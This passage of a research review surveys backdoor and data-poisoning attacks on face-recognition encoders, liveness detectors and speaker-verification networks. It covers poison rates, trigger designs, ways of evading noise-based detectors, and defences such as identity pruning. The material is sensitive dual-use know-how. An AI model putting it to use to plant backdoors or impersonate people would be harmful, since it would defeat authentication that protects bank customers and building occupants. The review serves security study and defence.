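In self-supervised training, a feature extractor, or encoder, learns from unlabelled pictures. One common method trains it to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same picture. The finished encoder has no named outputs, so customers train their own classifiers on its features. *BadEncoder* (2021) presented the first backdoor attack on such encoders and showed that classifiers for several tasks could inherit the backdoor from a single encoder.

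*FIDA*, by a third Chen group (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026), applied the idea to face encoders. The attacker trains a clean encoder further so that any face with the trigger gets features close to those of ten reference pictures from the target category, while other faces keep roughly their old features. The customer then freezes the encoder and trains a small classifier on clean, correctly labelled photographs. If the target category is among its labels, the classifier inherits the backdoor.

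The researchers used two collections of faces for pre-training and three tasks for the customer.

| Pre-training faces | Customer's task | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, FIDA encoder | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIKI_CROP | Race | 76.3% | 76.9% | 99.8% |
| WIKI_CROP | Emotion | 66.2% | 66.7% | 99.1% |
| WIKI_CROP | Age group | 63.6% | 62.3% | 99.9% |
| FairFace | Race | 79.7% | 76.5% | 99.4% |
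| FairFace | Emotion | 71.5% | 65.5% | 97.5% |
| FairFace | Age group | 65.7% | 65.1% | 99.3% |

With WIKI_CROP, the customer would have almost no sign that anything was wrong. The six-point loss on emotions with FairFace is harder to dismiss, although Chen, Yin and colleagues call the overall loss negligible.

They also ran three earlier attacks on the race task with WIKI_CROP. BadEncoder succeeded 93% of the time and left accuracy two points below the clean encoder's. DRUPE succeeded 97% of the time but lowered accuracy by more than ten points. GhostEncoder preserved accuracy but succeeded only 62% of the time.

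FIDA's main addition is a way to evade detectors that add noise to an image and measure how its features change. These detectors work because a triggered face's features usually stay stable under noise, so FIDA trains the encoder to make them change. Without this training, the detector SymND cut the attack's success rate on the race task from 99.7% to 1.2%, but it had no effect once the training was added. DECREE, which searches an encoder for small hidden triggers without using labels, also narrowly missed the backdoor. It flags encoders that score below 0.10, and this one scored 0.11.

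The customer froze the encoder in all of these tests, so the results do not show whether FIDA would survive full fine-tuning. Chen, Yin and colleagues also tried a form of distillation, using a set of clean images 4% the size of the pre-training set. The attack's success rate fell to 3% or 4% for emotion but remained at about 45% for race, and accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points.

The triggers imitate natural features such as glasses or thicker eyebrows. The researchers added them with software and did not test them on people in front of a camera. Strong blur and JPEG compression made the attack much less successful. Some people will have such features naturally, and the researchers did not measure how often these people would activate the backdoor by accident.

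Door systems do not admit people based on race, emotion or age labels. The closest test to face recognition was a search through photographs of about 90 people, where the attacker wanted the first result to come from a chosen demographic group rather than to show a specific person. This happened for 56% of triggered pictures with the FIDA encoder and 12% with the clean one. On pictures without the trigger, the clean encoder ranked the right person first 51% of the time and the FIDA encoder 44%, so both were far less accurate than the extractors in working door systems.

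## Poisoned fine-tuning of face embedding models

In the badge attack, the insider wants the model to output the director's name. An open-set extractor doesn't output names, so the attacker has to make it map faces with the trigger to a region of the embedding space reserved for them. The embeddings of all other faces have to stay roughly the same, or the system will fail its ordinary accuracy tests.

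### How a label can reserve a region

During training, developers attach a temporary last layer to the extractor. This layer holds one direction in the embedding space for each person in the training set. For every photograph, training compares the embedding's angle to the correct person's direction with its angles to everyone else's, and adjusts the network to make the first angle smaller. The developers then discard the layer and keep the extractor.

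Large-margin losses are designed to make this task harder. Suppose the embedding of a training photograph of Ana is 50° from her direction and 60° from Ben's. The cosines are 0.64 and 0.50, so a plain classifier would already get it right. With a margin of 30°, training treats Ana's angle as 80°, which has a cosine of only 0.17. It therefore keeps pulling the embedding strongly towards her direction until the real angle is below 30°. Among the common versions, SphereFace multiplies the angle, ArcFace adds to it, and CosFace subtracts from its cosine. All three pack the embeddings of each person's photographs into a narrow range of directions.

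An attacker can exploit this pull by giving photographs of many people with the trigger the same person's label. Training then draws their embeddings towards that person's direction. Two embeddings within 30° of that direction are at most 60° apart, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.50, enough to match at a threshold of 0.35. Removing the last layer after training discards the label, but the embeddings of faces with the trigger stay close together. The person whose label was used is only a placeholder and doesn't need to be present at the door.

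These attacks, called all-to-one, still need an insider to enrol with the trigger, as does the FIBA attack by Chen and colleagues. A master-face attack needs no insider, because one face, or any face with the trigger, matches every user's ordinary template.

### A face that works as a master key

In *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) describe what they believe was the first backdoor for open-set face verification, a master-face attack triggered by the attacker's own face.

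Their system compares embeddings with two trained layers instead of a fixed formula. Two identical copies of a trained network first turn the two photographs into 1,792 features each, and the system calculates the difference for every feature. The two layers then convert these differences into a probability that the photographs show the same person. The researchers froze the feature networks and planted the backdoor in these two layers.

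The three researchers trained these layers on about 20 million pairs of photographs. In 1% to 3% of the pairs, they replaced one photograph with a picture of the attacker and labelled the pair "same person". Each researcher played the attacker in turn, with ten photographs for training and three others for testing, taken with different cameras and in different light. The test used 5,749 enrolled people who were not in the training data.

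| Poison rate | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Attack success, one attempt | Attack success, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 0.6% to 1.8% | 1.5% to 2.7% |
| 1% | 93.5% to 94.3% | 56% to 79% | 84% to 86% |
| 2% | 93.1% to 94.3% | 82% to 97% | 95% to 99% |
| 3% | 93.2% to 94.4% | 85% to 98% | 99% |

The attacker does not have to choose a victim in advance and can impersonate people who enrol long after the attack. One researcher's success rate was lowest with a picture taken from the side, probably because most of their training pictures were frontal.

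A poison rate of 1% here means about 200,000 pairs, all made from the same ten photographs. The attacker therefore needs control of the training process, which Guo and colleagues consider realistic when a company pays a service provider to train its network. The clean version of the system was also weak, with 94.5% accuracy on LFW, compared with 98.9% to 99.8% for the clean extractors in the later study by Le Roux and colleagues.

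The trained matcher probably helped the attack, because it can learn to output "same person" for the kind of differences that the attacker's face produces. With cosine similarity, a single embedding would have to be close to everyone's template. The geometry that limited UniID makes this impossible for more than a few well-separated people.

### Changing the training loss

In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) tested whether closed-set attacks also work on extractors that use a fixed similarity measure. They planted conventional backdoors in classifiers for 5 to 100 people, then used the networks as open-set extractors.

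The fine-tuned models performed poorly, even on faces without a trigger. One test started from ArcFace, a well-known face model, and used a hat as the trigger, with the threshold set for an FMR of 0.1%. After training with five people, the FNMR on clean faces was 98%, so the system rejected almost every genuine user. With 100 people, it was still 41%. The backdoor was also unreliable, as the network trained with 100 people missed 26% of the matches the attacker wanted.

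The researchers then designed Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss, a loss for open-set extractors. *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Dane, 2023), a bachelor's thesis, presents an earlier form of the method with two parts. One part trains the network to behave normally when there is no trigger, and the other trains the malicious behaviour when there is one. Dane calls the attack highly effective, but the attacker has to replace the loss in the training code, so somebody who only contributes photographs to a collection cannot carry it out.

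### Poisoned photographs alone

Le Roux and colleagues showed that the attacker does not need to change the loss. They fine-tuned clean versions of five extractors (GhostFaceNetV2, IRSE50, MobileFaceNet, ResNet50 and RobFaceNet) on poisoned data with ordinary large-margin training. The data came from MS1MV2, a collection of about 5.8 million photographs of 85,742 people. In the main experiments, they added a trigger to 5% of the photographs and labelled all of these as the same person.

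With changed labels, the attack success rate was 100% on all seven test collections. The next table compares the clean extractors with backdoored copies whose trigger is a small patch. The FNMR figures come from IJB-B, a harder test collection. The table omits IRSE50 because its published results are inconsistent.

| Extractor | Accuracy on LFW, clean and poisoned | FNMR at an FMR of 0.1%, clean and poisoned | FNMR at an FMR of 0.01%, clean and poisoned |
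|---|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNetV2 | 98.9%, 99.2% | 16.7%, 14.5% | 30.7%, 26.3% |
| MobileFaceNet | 99.6%, 99.5% | 7.3%, 8.5% | 15.3%, 20.1% |
| ResNet50 | 99.5%, 99.8% | 5.8%, 5.4% | 10.6%, 11.0% |
| RobFaceNet | 99.4%, 99.5% | 11.7%, 11.9% | 24.2%, 25.8% |

The error curves of clean and poisoned extractors are very similar overall. MobileFaceNet is a partial exception, since its poisoned copy rejected about five more of every hundred genuine users at the strictest threshold. GhostFaceNetV2 became more accurate, perhaps because fine-tuning trained it further on mostly clean photographs. An operator without a clean copy to compare against would have no reason to suspect either model.

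These results seem to contradict those of Voth and colleagues, but the two groups trained on very different data. A network that has to separate only 100 people can lose much of its ability to tell everybody else apart. Le Roux and colleagues kept all 85,742 people in the training data, so the extractor had to keep performing its normal task well while it learned the backdoor. The difference in training data probably explains most of the disagreement, although neither group tested this directly.

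The attack was much less reliable when the poisoned photographs kept their correct labels. Here, the researchers added the trigger only to photographs of the placeholder. On extractors other than IRSE50, a small patch succeeded at most 7% of the time, and a pattern spread over the whole face succeeded 6% to 84% of the time. A pattern in the shape of a FIBA disguise succeeded 100% of the time, but the researchers tested it on only one extractor, and FIBA patterns already work well on clean extractors.

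In two settings, both involving IRSE50, training failed to converge and did not produce a usable network. An earlier version of the paper identifies one as the whole-face pattern with correct labels. The other cannot be identified from the results table, because the low scores appear in different rows for different measures.

### Master faces on modern extractors

Le Roux and colleagues also tried to create a trigger that would match people who had enrolled normally. In one version, they put the trigger on random photographs and shuffled the labels. In the other, they left the labels alone and added a term to the loss:

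total loss = face recognition loss + *λ* × (average distance between clean and triggered embeddings)

The number *λ* sets how strongly training pulls the two groups together. This second version requires control of the training code.

Neither version worked well. The highest success rate in any test was 15.2%, for GhostFaceNetV2 with a whole-face pattern on a dataset that pairs frontal photographs with profiles. The success rate for the same network on LFW was only 0.9%. The network also misjudged about 7% of ordinary pairs in the profile test, so some of the 15.2% may be recognition errors unrelated to the backdoor.

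The same geometric limit probably explains this, because large-margin training pushes different people's embeddings apart. Pulling them all towards the trigger's embedding would make ordinary users match one another, which an accuracy test would reveal. Another method might still succeed, for example by making the triggered embedding depend on the claimed identity, but a normal extractor never receives the claimed identity.

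### How few photographs are enough

To find the lowest poison rate that works, Le Roux and colleagues repeated the small-patch attack on MobileFaceNet with fewer and fewer relabelled photographs. The table converts their rates into approximate image counts, assuming they used the whole collection. During training, the network processes photographs in batches of 1,024 and adjusts its weights after each batch.

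| Poison rate | Poisoned photographs | Average number per batch | Attack success on seven test collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (5%) | 291,000 | 51 | 100% |
| 0.01 (1%) | 58,000 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.005 (0.5%) | 29,000 | 5 | 99.9% to 100% |
| 0.001 (0.1%) | 5,800 | 1 | 96.1% to 99.3% |
| 0.0005 (0.05%) | 2,900 | 0.5 | 99.5% to 100% |
| 0.0001 (0.01%) | 580 | 0.1 | 0.4% to 4.2% |

The attack worked almost perfectly with one poisoned photograph in every two batches and failed with one in every ten. Le Roux and colleagues think the network forgets the trigger when too many clean batches come between poisoned ones. They describe the critical point as roughly one poisoned photograph per batch, but in their results it is lower, between one in every two batches and one in every ten.

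Forgetting is a plausible explanation, but the experiment does not prove it, because at the lowest rate the network was also trained on only a fifth as many poisoned examples as at the next rate up. Separating the two explanations would require keeping the number of poisoned photographs fixed and changing the batch size.

Whether the attack depends on the rate or the number of poisoned photographs matters to anyone who fine-tunes on a smaller collection. If it depends on the rate, 25 poisoned photographs might be enough in a set of 50,000, but if it depends on the number, the attacker would still need hundreds or thousands.

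Even 2,900 photographs are hard to hide under one name, since that is more than 40 times the MS1MV2 average of 68 per person. Le Roux and colleagues recommend using large collections with many people and limiting the number of photographs of each person. In MS1MV2, a limit of 500 would keep a single placeholder below 580 photographs, the number at which the attack failed. But in a collection of 500,000 photographs, the same limit would allow a poison rate of 0.1%, at which the attack succeeded. The researchers didn't test an attacker who spreads the poison over several placeholders.

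Poisoning with correct labels may have worked so badly partly because the trigger rarely appeared in training. Even if the attacker put it on all 68 photographs of a typical person, one of them would appear only about once every 84 batches.

### From the extractor to the whole system

To test whole systems, Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two liveness networks and five extractors into 20 pipelines, and placed a backdoor in one component at a time. They calculated each survival rate as:

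survival rate = (share of triggered faces detected) × (share accepted as live) × (share of triggered pairs that match)

For a poisoned MobileFaceNet and a small patch in one pipeline, this gives 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978 = 19.8%. The table shows other attacks on the same pipeline, where every component was clean except the one named in the first column.

| Component with the backdoor | Trigger | Detected | Accepted as live | Matched | Survival rate |
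|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, misplaces landmarks | Whole-face pattern | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Detector, reports a false face | Square patch | 99.9% | 58.3% | 99.7% | 58.1% |
| Liveness check | Glasses | 97.0% | 86.6% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Liveness check | Small patch | 99.3% | 43.3% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Liveness check | Whole-face pattern | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% |
| Extractor | Small patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
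| Extractor | Whole-face pattern | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% |

The formula counts the detector and the liveness check only once, although both the insider's enrolment picture and the attacker's login picture pass through them in the researchers' diagram. If each picture had a single, independent chance of passing, the survival rate in the small-patch example would be about 4% instead of 19.8%. Counting the checks once makes sense if the insider can keep trying until enrolment succeeds.

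The label on one column of the original table also needs correcting. It presents 96% for ordinary faces at the clean liveness check as a false rejection rate, which would mean that the check turned away almost everybody. An earlier version of the paper calls the corresponding figure an acceptance rate, and its text describes how triggers lower it. The extractor results are also labelled "false rejection", yet they show 99.6% for a damaged network that, according to the paper, matched every pair of faces. The 96% is therefore almost certainly the share of ordinary faces that the liveness check accepted.

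This reverses the earlier conclusion about FIBA, which relied on the printed label. Wearing the FIBA pattern reduced a person's chance of passing the liveness check from 96% to about 25%. The check gave that pipeline real protection, but an attacker allowed several attempts would still have a good chance of getting in.

### Why a clean extractor makes false matches

One attack trains the detector to misplace the eyes, nose and mouth as if the head were tilted by 30°. The alignment step then corrects for this false tilt and makes an upright face crooked. A clean extractor, which has learned from upright faces, apparently responds more to the tilt and the trigger than to the person. In the other attack, the detector reports a face where there is only a printed pattern. Both samples in a pair then show the same pattern, so it is unsurprising that nearly all pairs match.

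The landmark attack's success depended heavily on the liveness network. With the network in the table, 97.6% of the crooked faces passed the liveness check and the survival rate was 93.4%. With the other liveness network and the same detector and extractor, 1.6% passed and the survival rate was 0.9%.

A poisoned liveness check leads to false matches only if the trigger also confuses the extractor. The glasses cover the eyes, which face networks rely on heavily, and the clean extractor matched 62.5% of pairs wearing them. It matched only 2.9% of pairs with a small patch near the edge of the face, so getting that patch past the liveness check gained the attacker almost nothing.

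In the same rows, matches with a small patch rose from about 3% on a clean extractor to 98% on a poisoned one, while matches with the whole-face pattern rose only from 90% to 95%. The tests may have used different photographs, but much of the whole-face pattern's success evidently has little to do with poisoning. An attacker would also struggle to cover a real face evenly with such a pattern.

These pipelines used lenient thresholds. The one in the table matched about 4% of ordinary pairs of different people, and the glasses produced matches in 62.5% of cases. With IRSE50, those rates were only 0.7% and 24%. Stricter thresholds would therefore probably weaken attacks that only confuse a clean extractor. They might do less against a poisoned one, since IRSE50 still matched 96% of pairs with the small patch.

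The damaged GhostFaceNetV2 mentioned above, from the master-face experiments, looked normal when the researchers tested it alone. They suspect that the alignment step in the pipeline added grey borders that resembled the trigger. An operator would notice such a failure as soon as strangers started to match, but testing the extractor on already aligned photographs would not reveal it.

Some systems also reject poor-quality pictures before the liveness check. In a preliminary test, a quality checker accepted between 70% and 90% of faces with a trigger. The survival rate for the small patch was 51.3% with the checker and 19.8% without it. Adding a checker cannot let more of the same pictures through, so the two tests must have differed in some other way, and their survival rates are not comparable.

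### A sticky note on two different days

For a physical test, Le Roux and colleagues used an ordinary sticky note as the trigger. They photographed it 20 times from different angles and added the cut-out notes to training photographs to poison a MobileFaceNet. The attack succeeded every time on digital images.

They then photographed ten people with a real note, nine times over two days, and ran the pictures through a complete pipeline. The attack got through the pipeline for about 70% of more than 50 pairs of different people photographed on the same day. The rate fell to about 20% for pairs from different days, which the researchers attribute to changes in lighting and other conditions. The note also stopped working when a hand covered much of it or when somebody drew on it or creased it.

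The lower figure is the better estimate of how often an attack on a door would succeed, because the insider would usually enrol some days before the attacker arrives. At that rate, roughly one attempt in five would still succeed. Neither percentage is precise, because both come from only ten people and one room.

The researchers also printed triggers for the poisoned detectors. When the insider and the attacker both used the pattern that the detector mistakes for a face, the survival rate was above 95%. In the landmark attack, the landmarks flickered between their correct and false positions, so the researchers did not calculate a survival rate.

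### Poisoned liveness detectors with correct labels

A reviewer could find the poison in Le Roux and colleagues' liveness training data by looking for printed photographs and screens labelled as live. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) tried to avoid such mislabelled images. They used a neural network to embed features of one chosen spoof picture in pictures of living people, which kept their correct label. The changes were hard to see apart from small differences around the eyes and mouth. A liveness detector trained on these pictures may learn to accept the chosen spoof.

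They tested two detectors on two public video collections. The error rate in the table is the average of the share of living people that the detector rejects and its highest acceptance rate across spoof types.

| Detector and test | Poison rate | Error rate before and after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| STDN, trained on prints and tested on screens | 50% | 12.7%, 19.1% | 100% |
| PatchNet, varied poses and expressions | 60% | 2.6%, 2.0% | 100% |
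| PatchNet, unfamiliar cameras | 80% | 8.4%, 8.0% | 43% |

The second row is the most worrying for an operator because the detector accepted the chosen spoof every time, while its ordinary error rate fell slightly. In the first row, the error rate rose by half, although Iwamatsu and colleagues write that it hardly changed. STDN also resisted the attack in the test with varied poses and expressions; the researchers could not raise the success rate without damaging ordinary detection.

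The poison rates are the main reason for doubt, because an outsider who adds pictures to a public collection cannot normally replace half of it or more. Someone who supplies the entire collection could, but would have easier ways to tamper with the detector. Le Roux and colleagues needed a poison rate of only 10% with changed labels. The success rates also refer to a spoof picture chosen in advance, so they do not show that the poisoned detector would accept other photographs or screens.

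### Removing the people a network learns too quickly

While training poisoned extractors from scratch, Le Roux and colleagues noticed that the networks usually learned the placeholder identity before the others. A simple trigger is the same in every picture, while real faces vary with age, pose and light. The researchers used this difference in learning speed to develop a defence called early identity pruning.

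The developer records how often the network recognises each person in the training data. After every 500 batches, the developer removes the person it recognises most often and restarts the count, stopping after ten removals. In tests with all five extractor designs, this removed the placeholder, and the attack's success rate fell to zero by batch 3,000. The other nine people removed were harmless, but losing them from a collection of 85,742 did not noticeably reduce the finished network's accuracy.

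The published pseudocode selects the person with the lowest accuracy, which would leave the placeholder in the data, so implementers should follow the description in the text instead.

The defence has not been tested against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could use more than ten placeholders, or choose a trigger that takes longer to learn. The defence applies to training from scratch, whereas the successful attacks in the main experiments began with a finished clean extractor. That extractor already recognises most of the genuine people at the start of fine-tuning, so the placeholder would probably not stand out as the one learned fastest. A customer who receives a finished extractor has no training run to watch, and would need a check such as model pairing, which compares the extractor's embeddings with those of another network.

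## Backdoors in speaker verification

Attempts to make one face match every enrolled person mostly failed on modern extractors, so an attacker who poisons a face extractor usually needs an insider to enrol with the trigger. Research on speaker verification has instead focused on attackers who have no insider and know nothing about the people they want to impersonate.

Speaker verification checks whether a recording comes from the person the speaker claims to be. Some banks use it for telephone customers. According to *What is Voice ID?*, AIB, an Irish bank, first verifies a caller in the normal way, then asks the caller to repeat "My Voice is my Password" and stores a voice template, usually called a voiceprint.

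The extractor turns each enrolment recording into an embedding, and the template is often the average of these embeddings. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification*, write it as

*v* = (*f*(*x*₁) + … + *f*(*x*ₙ)) / *n*

where *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the recordings and *f* is the extractor. Suppose Ana's three recordings give (4, 2), (5, 3) and (3, 4). Her template is (4, 3), and the system compares later recordings with it by cosine similarity, as a face system does.

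The system is open-set, and customers usually enrol after training. An attacker who poisons the training data therefore doesn't know who the customers will be and can't label a recording with a customer's name.

### A different sound for each group of speakers

Zhai and colleagues relied on the chance that an unknown customer would sound like someone in the training set. They used a clean extractor to compute each training speaker's average embedding, grouped the speakers into 20 clusters of similar voices, and gave each cluster its own quiet sound, which they added to some of its recordings. Training then links each sound to one region of the embedding space. To impersonate a customer, the attacker plays the 20 sounds in turn, and the attack succeeds if one of them produces an embedding close enough to the customer's template.

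The researchers tested two network designs on TIMIT, a collection of high-quality recordings of 630 people, and on a sample of 500 people from VoxCeleb, a collection of noisy speech from YouTube. They used a poison rate of 15% and held back a tenth of each collection for testing. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of the 20 sounds passed.

| Network and collection | Equal error rate, clean and poisoned | Attack success, clean and poisoned |
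|---|---|---|
| d-vector, TIMIT | 4.3%, 5.3% | 2.5%, 63.5% |
| x-vector, TIMIT | 3.1%, 4.0% | 0.0%, 47.3% |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 12.0%, 13.0% | 4.0%, 52.0% |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 11.3%, 15.7% | 0.8%, 45.0% |

Ordinary errors rose by about one percentage point in three cases and by 4.4 points in the fourth. Even the clean networks were weak by the standards of a real login system. Both VoxCeleb versions would accept more than one stranger in ten at the equal-error threshold, and Zhai and colleagues did not test a stricter one.

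They also tried one sound for all speakers. In three of the four cases, it passed verification at most 2.5% of the time. In the fourth, d-vector on VoxCeleb, it passed 99.5% of the time, but the equal error rate rose from 12.0% to 21.1% because the network had learned to represent everyone's voices as similar.

### What a limit on attempts would stop

Playing 20 sounds can take up to 20 login attempts. Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, put the number at up to 25 and call this unrealistic because most systems limit attempts. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MASTERKEY* (not the Guo group that studied master faces), assume 40 sounds of six seconds each, or four minutes of playback.

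The protection a limit gives depends on what happens when the attacker reaches it. According to Ping Identity's *Lockout policy*, its PingOne Recognize service by default blocks a user for ten minutes after five failures within ten minutes. An attacker who plays five of the 20 sounds, chosen at random, succeeds in at least a quarter of the cases where playing all 20 would succeed. For d-vector on TIMIT, the success rate would be at least 16% instead of 63.5%, and higher if some customers match several sounds. A ten-minute block only slows the attacker, who can get through all 20 sounds with three waits. Requiring another proof of identity after five failures, as Face ID does, would end the attack on that account.

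An attacker who doesn't care which customer they impersonate can move on to the next account after five failures. To stop this, the operator would have to count failures by phone number or device as well as by account.

### One voice for everybody

Guo and colleagues used a single trigger to try to avoid the limit. They generated an artificial voice whose embedding lies near the average of many speakers, and added it to the recordings of everyone in the training set. The attacker needs no recording of the victim. The researchers fine-tuned six existing networks at a poison rate of 15% and tested the trigger on 310 people who were not in the training data. The table gives the results for a training loss designed for speaker verification.

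| Network | Equal error rate, clean and poisoned | Attack success, clean and poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 4.8%, 5.7% | 0%, 100% |
| VGG-M | 9.4%, 8.5% | 52.2%, 87.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.4%, 8.7% | 4.7%, 78.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 7.8%, 6.8% | 0%, 72.4% |
| AERT | 11.3%, 7.5% | 0%, 77.8% |
| ECAPA | 5.6%, 9.6% | 64.1%, 79.6% |

With an ordinary classification loss, the success rates were similar, at 71% to 100%, but the equal error rate rose on every network and more than doubled on D-Vector and ECAPA.

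The clean VGG-M and ECAPA networks already accepted the trigger for more than half of the people, so poisoning explains only part of the attack's success on them. At a poison rate of 1%, the attack still succeeded more than 40% of the time on three of four networks, but one of these was VGG-M, which accepted the trigger 52% of the time without poisoning. On D-Vector, the attack failed completely once the poison rate fell below 9%.

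The threshold is a more serious problem. Guo and colleagues counted any similarity above 0.75 as a success, whichever network they were testing. In one test, the trigger passed for all 921 enrolled people, with an average similarity of 0.92. One embedding can be that similar to so many people's embeddings only if those are also similar to one another. If the trigger's average similarity to a large group is *s*, the average similarity between two members of the group is at least *s*², or 0.85 here. Since no similarity can exceed 1, more than a third of the comparisons between different people must also have scored above 0.75. An operator who kept that threshold would soon notice the system accepting strangers, and one who raised it might also block the trigger. The equal error rate does not reveal the problem, because evaluators calculate it at whichever threshold balances the two kinds of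 error.

The paper's comparison with the clustering attack is also unreliable. It lists an equal error rate of 13.0% and a success rate of 52.0% for that attack on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, but Zhai and colleagues reported those same figures for VoxCeleb.

The trigger survived real sound transmission. When the researchers played it through a loudspeaker up to a metre from a phone, its success rate was mostly above 80%. It also worked over a telephone call, although the paper gives the success rate as 80% on all six networks in one place and more than 60% on average in another.

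Because the artificial voice resembles an average speaker, its recordings don't form a separate group in the training data. A detector that looks for such groups found all the poisoned recordings from the clustering attack but only 8% to 28% of those from MASTERKEY. Guo and colleagues instead removed recordings that were unusually close to the average of the whole collection. In a test with 2,500 clean and 50 poisoned recordings, this method caught all 50 with no false alarms. They did not test an attacker who moves the trigger away from that average to avoid the check.

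### An attacker's own voice as the key

In *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2023), the trigger is the attacker's own voice. The attacker trains the network to score recordings of that voice as highly similar to everyone else's templates. To do this, the attacker must control the training process, as when a company hires somebody else to build its model.

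The best version succeeded 92.0% of the time on TIMIT and 87.4% on VoxCeleb. The equal error rate rose from 4.3% to 4.5% on TIMIT and from 12.0% to 14.4% on VoxCeleb. (The paper's text gives 13.9% for VoxCeleb, but its table lists that figure for a version that succeeded only 74.8% of the time.) Zhao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any one of several recordings passed, so a limit on attempts could lower these rates too. They also used the same ten recordings in training and in the attack, so the results show that the network accepts known recordings, but not that it would accept the attacker's live voice.

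The researchers reached these success rates by adding a term to the training loss. When they kept the ordinary loss and only swapped the attacker's recordings into other speakers' data, the attack succeeded at most 36% of the time on TIMIT and 22% on VoxCeleb. Someone who can only contribute recordings to a collection would be limited to something like this weaker attack.

### The target and the victim

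Fortier and colleagues distinguish the target from the victim, two roles that earlier work often treats as one. The target is the training speaker whose name the attacker puts on the poisoned recordings. The victim is the enrolled customer whom the attacker later impersonates. In a closed-set system they are the same person, but in speaker verification the victim is usually not in the training data.

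The placeholder in Le Roux and colleagues' face attack is a target in this sense. It didn't matter whom the placeholder resembled, because an insider enrolled with the trigger. Without an insider, the trigger moves the attacker's recording towards the target's embedding, and the recording passes verification only if the victim's template happens to be close to that embedding.

The researchers used clicking sounds as triggers and trained on VoxCeleb2, which has 5,994 speakers. They began with closed-set speaker identification, which newer attacks such as *GDBack* (2026) also address. With one target, they poisoned 0.85% of the training recordings, and the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time. With 50 targets, each with its own click, the average success rate fell to 66%. Accuracy on clean recordings in that case was 91.1%, compared with 92.2% without poisoning.

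They then used networks with 20 targets for verification. In one test, they kept the targets from the identification experiment and paired each with the most similar of 1,211 enrolled people. Similarity within the pairs ranged from 0.33 to 0.73, and most attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time. In the other test, they searched for the 20 most similar pairs before choosing the targets. Their similarity ranged from 0.75 to 0.98, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time for several pairs above 0.80, although it failed for some equally similar pairs. The equal error rate rose only from 2.38% to 2.61% in the first test and to 2.55% in the second.

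The second test shows the best case for an attacker, since a real one would need to know in advance who will enrol. Pairs with a similarity above 0.80 were also rare. For most enrolled people, the closest training speaker had a similarity of only 0.50 to 0.70. When two voices are as similar as those in the best pairs, the target might well pass as the victim without a backdoor. In those cases, the trigger lets other people exploit a false match that the system was already likely to make.

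Fortier and colleagues also tried the clustering attack on VoxCeleb2 and could not get it to work. The larger collection should have helped the attacker, because it contains more voices that an unknown customer might resemble. But their network was far more accurate than those in the 2020 study, with a clean equal error rate of 2.4%. This may explain the failure, because a network that separates voices well leaves fewer customers close to any one trigger.

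### Interfering with a customer's enrolment

An attacker who can get near a customer may not need to tamper with the training data. In *Enrollment-stage Backdoor Attacks on Speaker Recognition Systems via Adversarial Ultrasound* (Li, Ze and colleagues, 2023), the attacker plays a sound too high for people to hear while the customer is registering. The microphone records it along with the customer's voice, and the stored template ends up close to both.

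In tests with recordings of 12 people, the system then accepted the customer 97.2% of the time and the attacker's sound 95.9% of the time. The attack also worked when the researchers played the sound through the air, with success rates above 90% in three rooms. When they used a sound designed for one network against six others, its success rate ranged from 41% to 99%.

This resembles UniID, in which one record matches several faces, but here the person who enrols is an unsuspecting victim. Under the formula used for UniID, a template midway between two unrelated embeddings has a similarity of 0.71 to each. Li and colleagues used thresholds of 0.69 and 0.72 for their main network, so a template can match two sources even at a threshold that looks high.

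The attacker needs recordings of the victim, a separate sound for each victim, and equipment near the device during enrolment. Someone with recordings could also try to replay or imitate the victim's voice, so the backdoor is most worth the extra effort against a system that detects such copies. Li and colleagues expect the backdoor to fade if the system keeps updating the template with the customer's genuine speech. Automatic updates would then hinder this attack, whereas the face attacks used them to poison a template. An existing detector for inaudible sound attacks missed about 88% of the samples, but another, which the researchers adapted to use two microphone channels, caught about 98%.

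### How voices differ from faces

Voice systems have the same two weak points as face systems, the extractor and the template, but their scores are on a different scale. The seven speaker networks that Li and colleagues tested had thresholds between 0.64 and 0.79 at the equal error rate, compared with the usual 0.22 to 0.33 for the face models in the FIBA study. Recordings of different people can also score higher, so the higher thresholds don't make the speaker systems stricter. The difference in scale may also help explain why a single trigger worked better on voices than on faces, since large-margin training keeps different people's faces far apart.

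A caller who plays a trigger over the telephone is also out of sight, whereas a guard might notice a pattern on somebody's face. Software therefore has to detect the trigger, for example by checking each recording as it arrives. The detector in *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) alters each recording in several ways and looks for decisions that are unusually stable or unusually fragile. It requires access only to the system's decisions, and its average equal error rate across seven audio backdoors was 4.5%.

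The tests described here ran poisoned speaker networks without a separate check for replayed or synthetic speech. A replay check should reject MASTERKEY's artificial voice when it is played through a loudspeaker, so the published success rates probably overstate the risk to a bank that uses such a check.

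## Measuring accuracy for victims, attackers and everyone else

A backdoor that lets one person pass as another can also leave a model unable to recognise one of the two. Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues at Idiap, a Swiss research institute, therefore measured accuracy separately for the attacker and the victim in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*. They planted one-to-one backdoors, which, unlike all-to-one backdoors, need a particular attacker as well as a trigger.

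### Four measures for one backdoor

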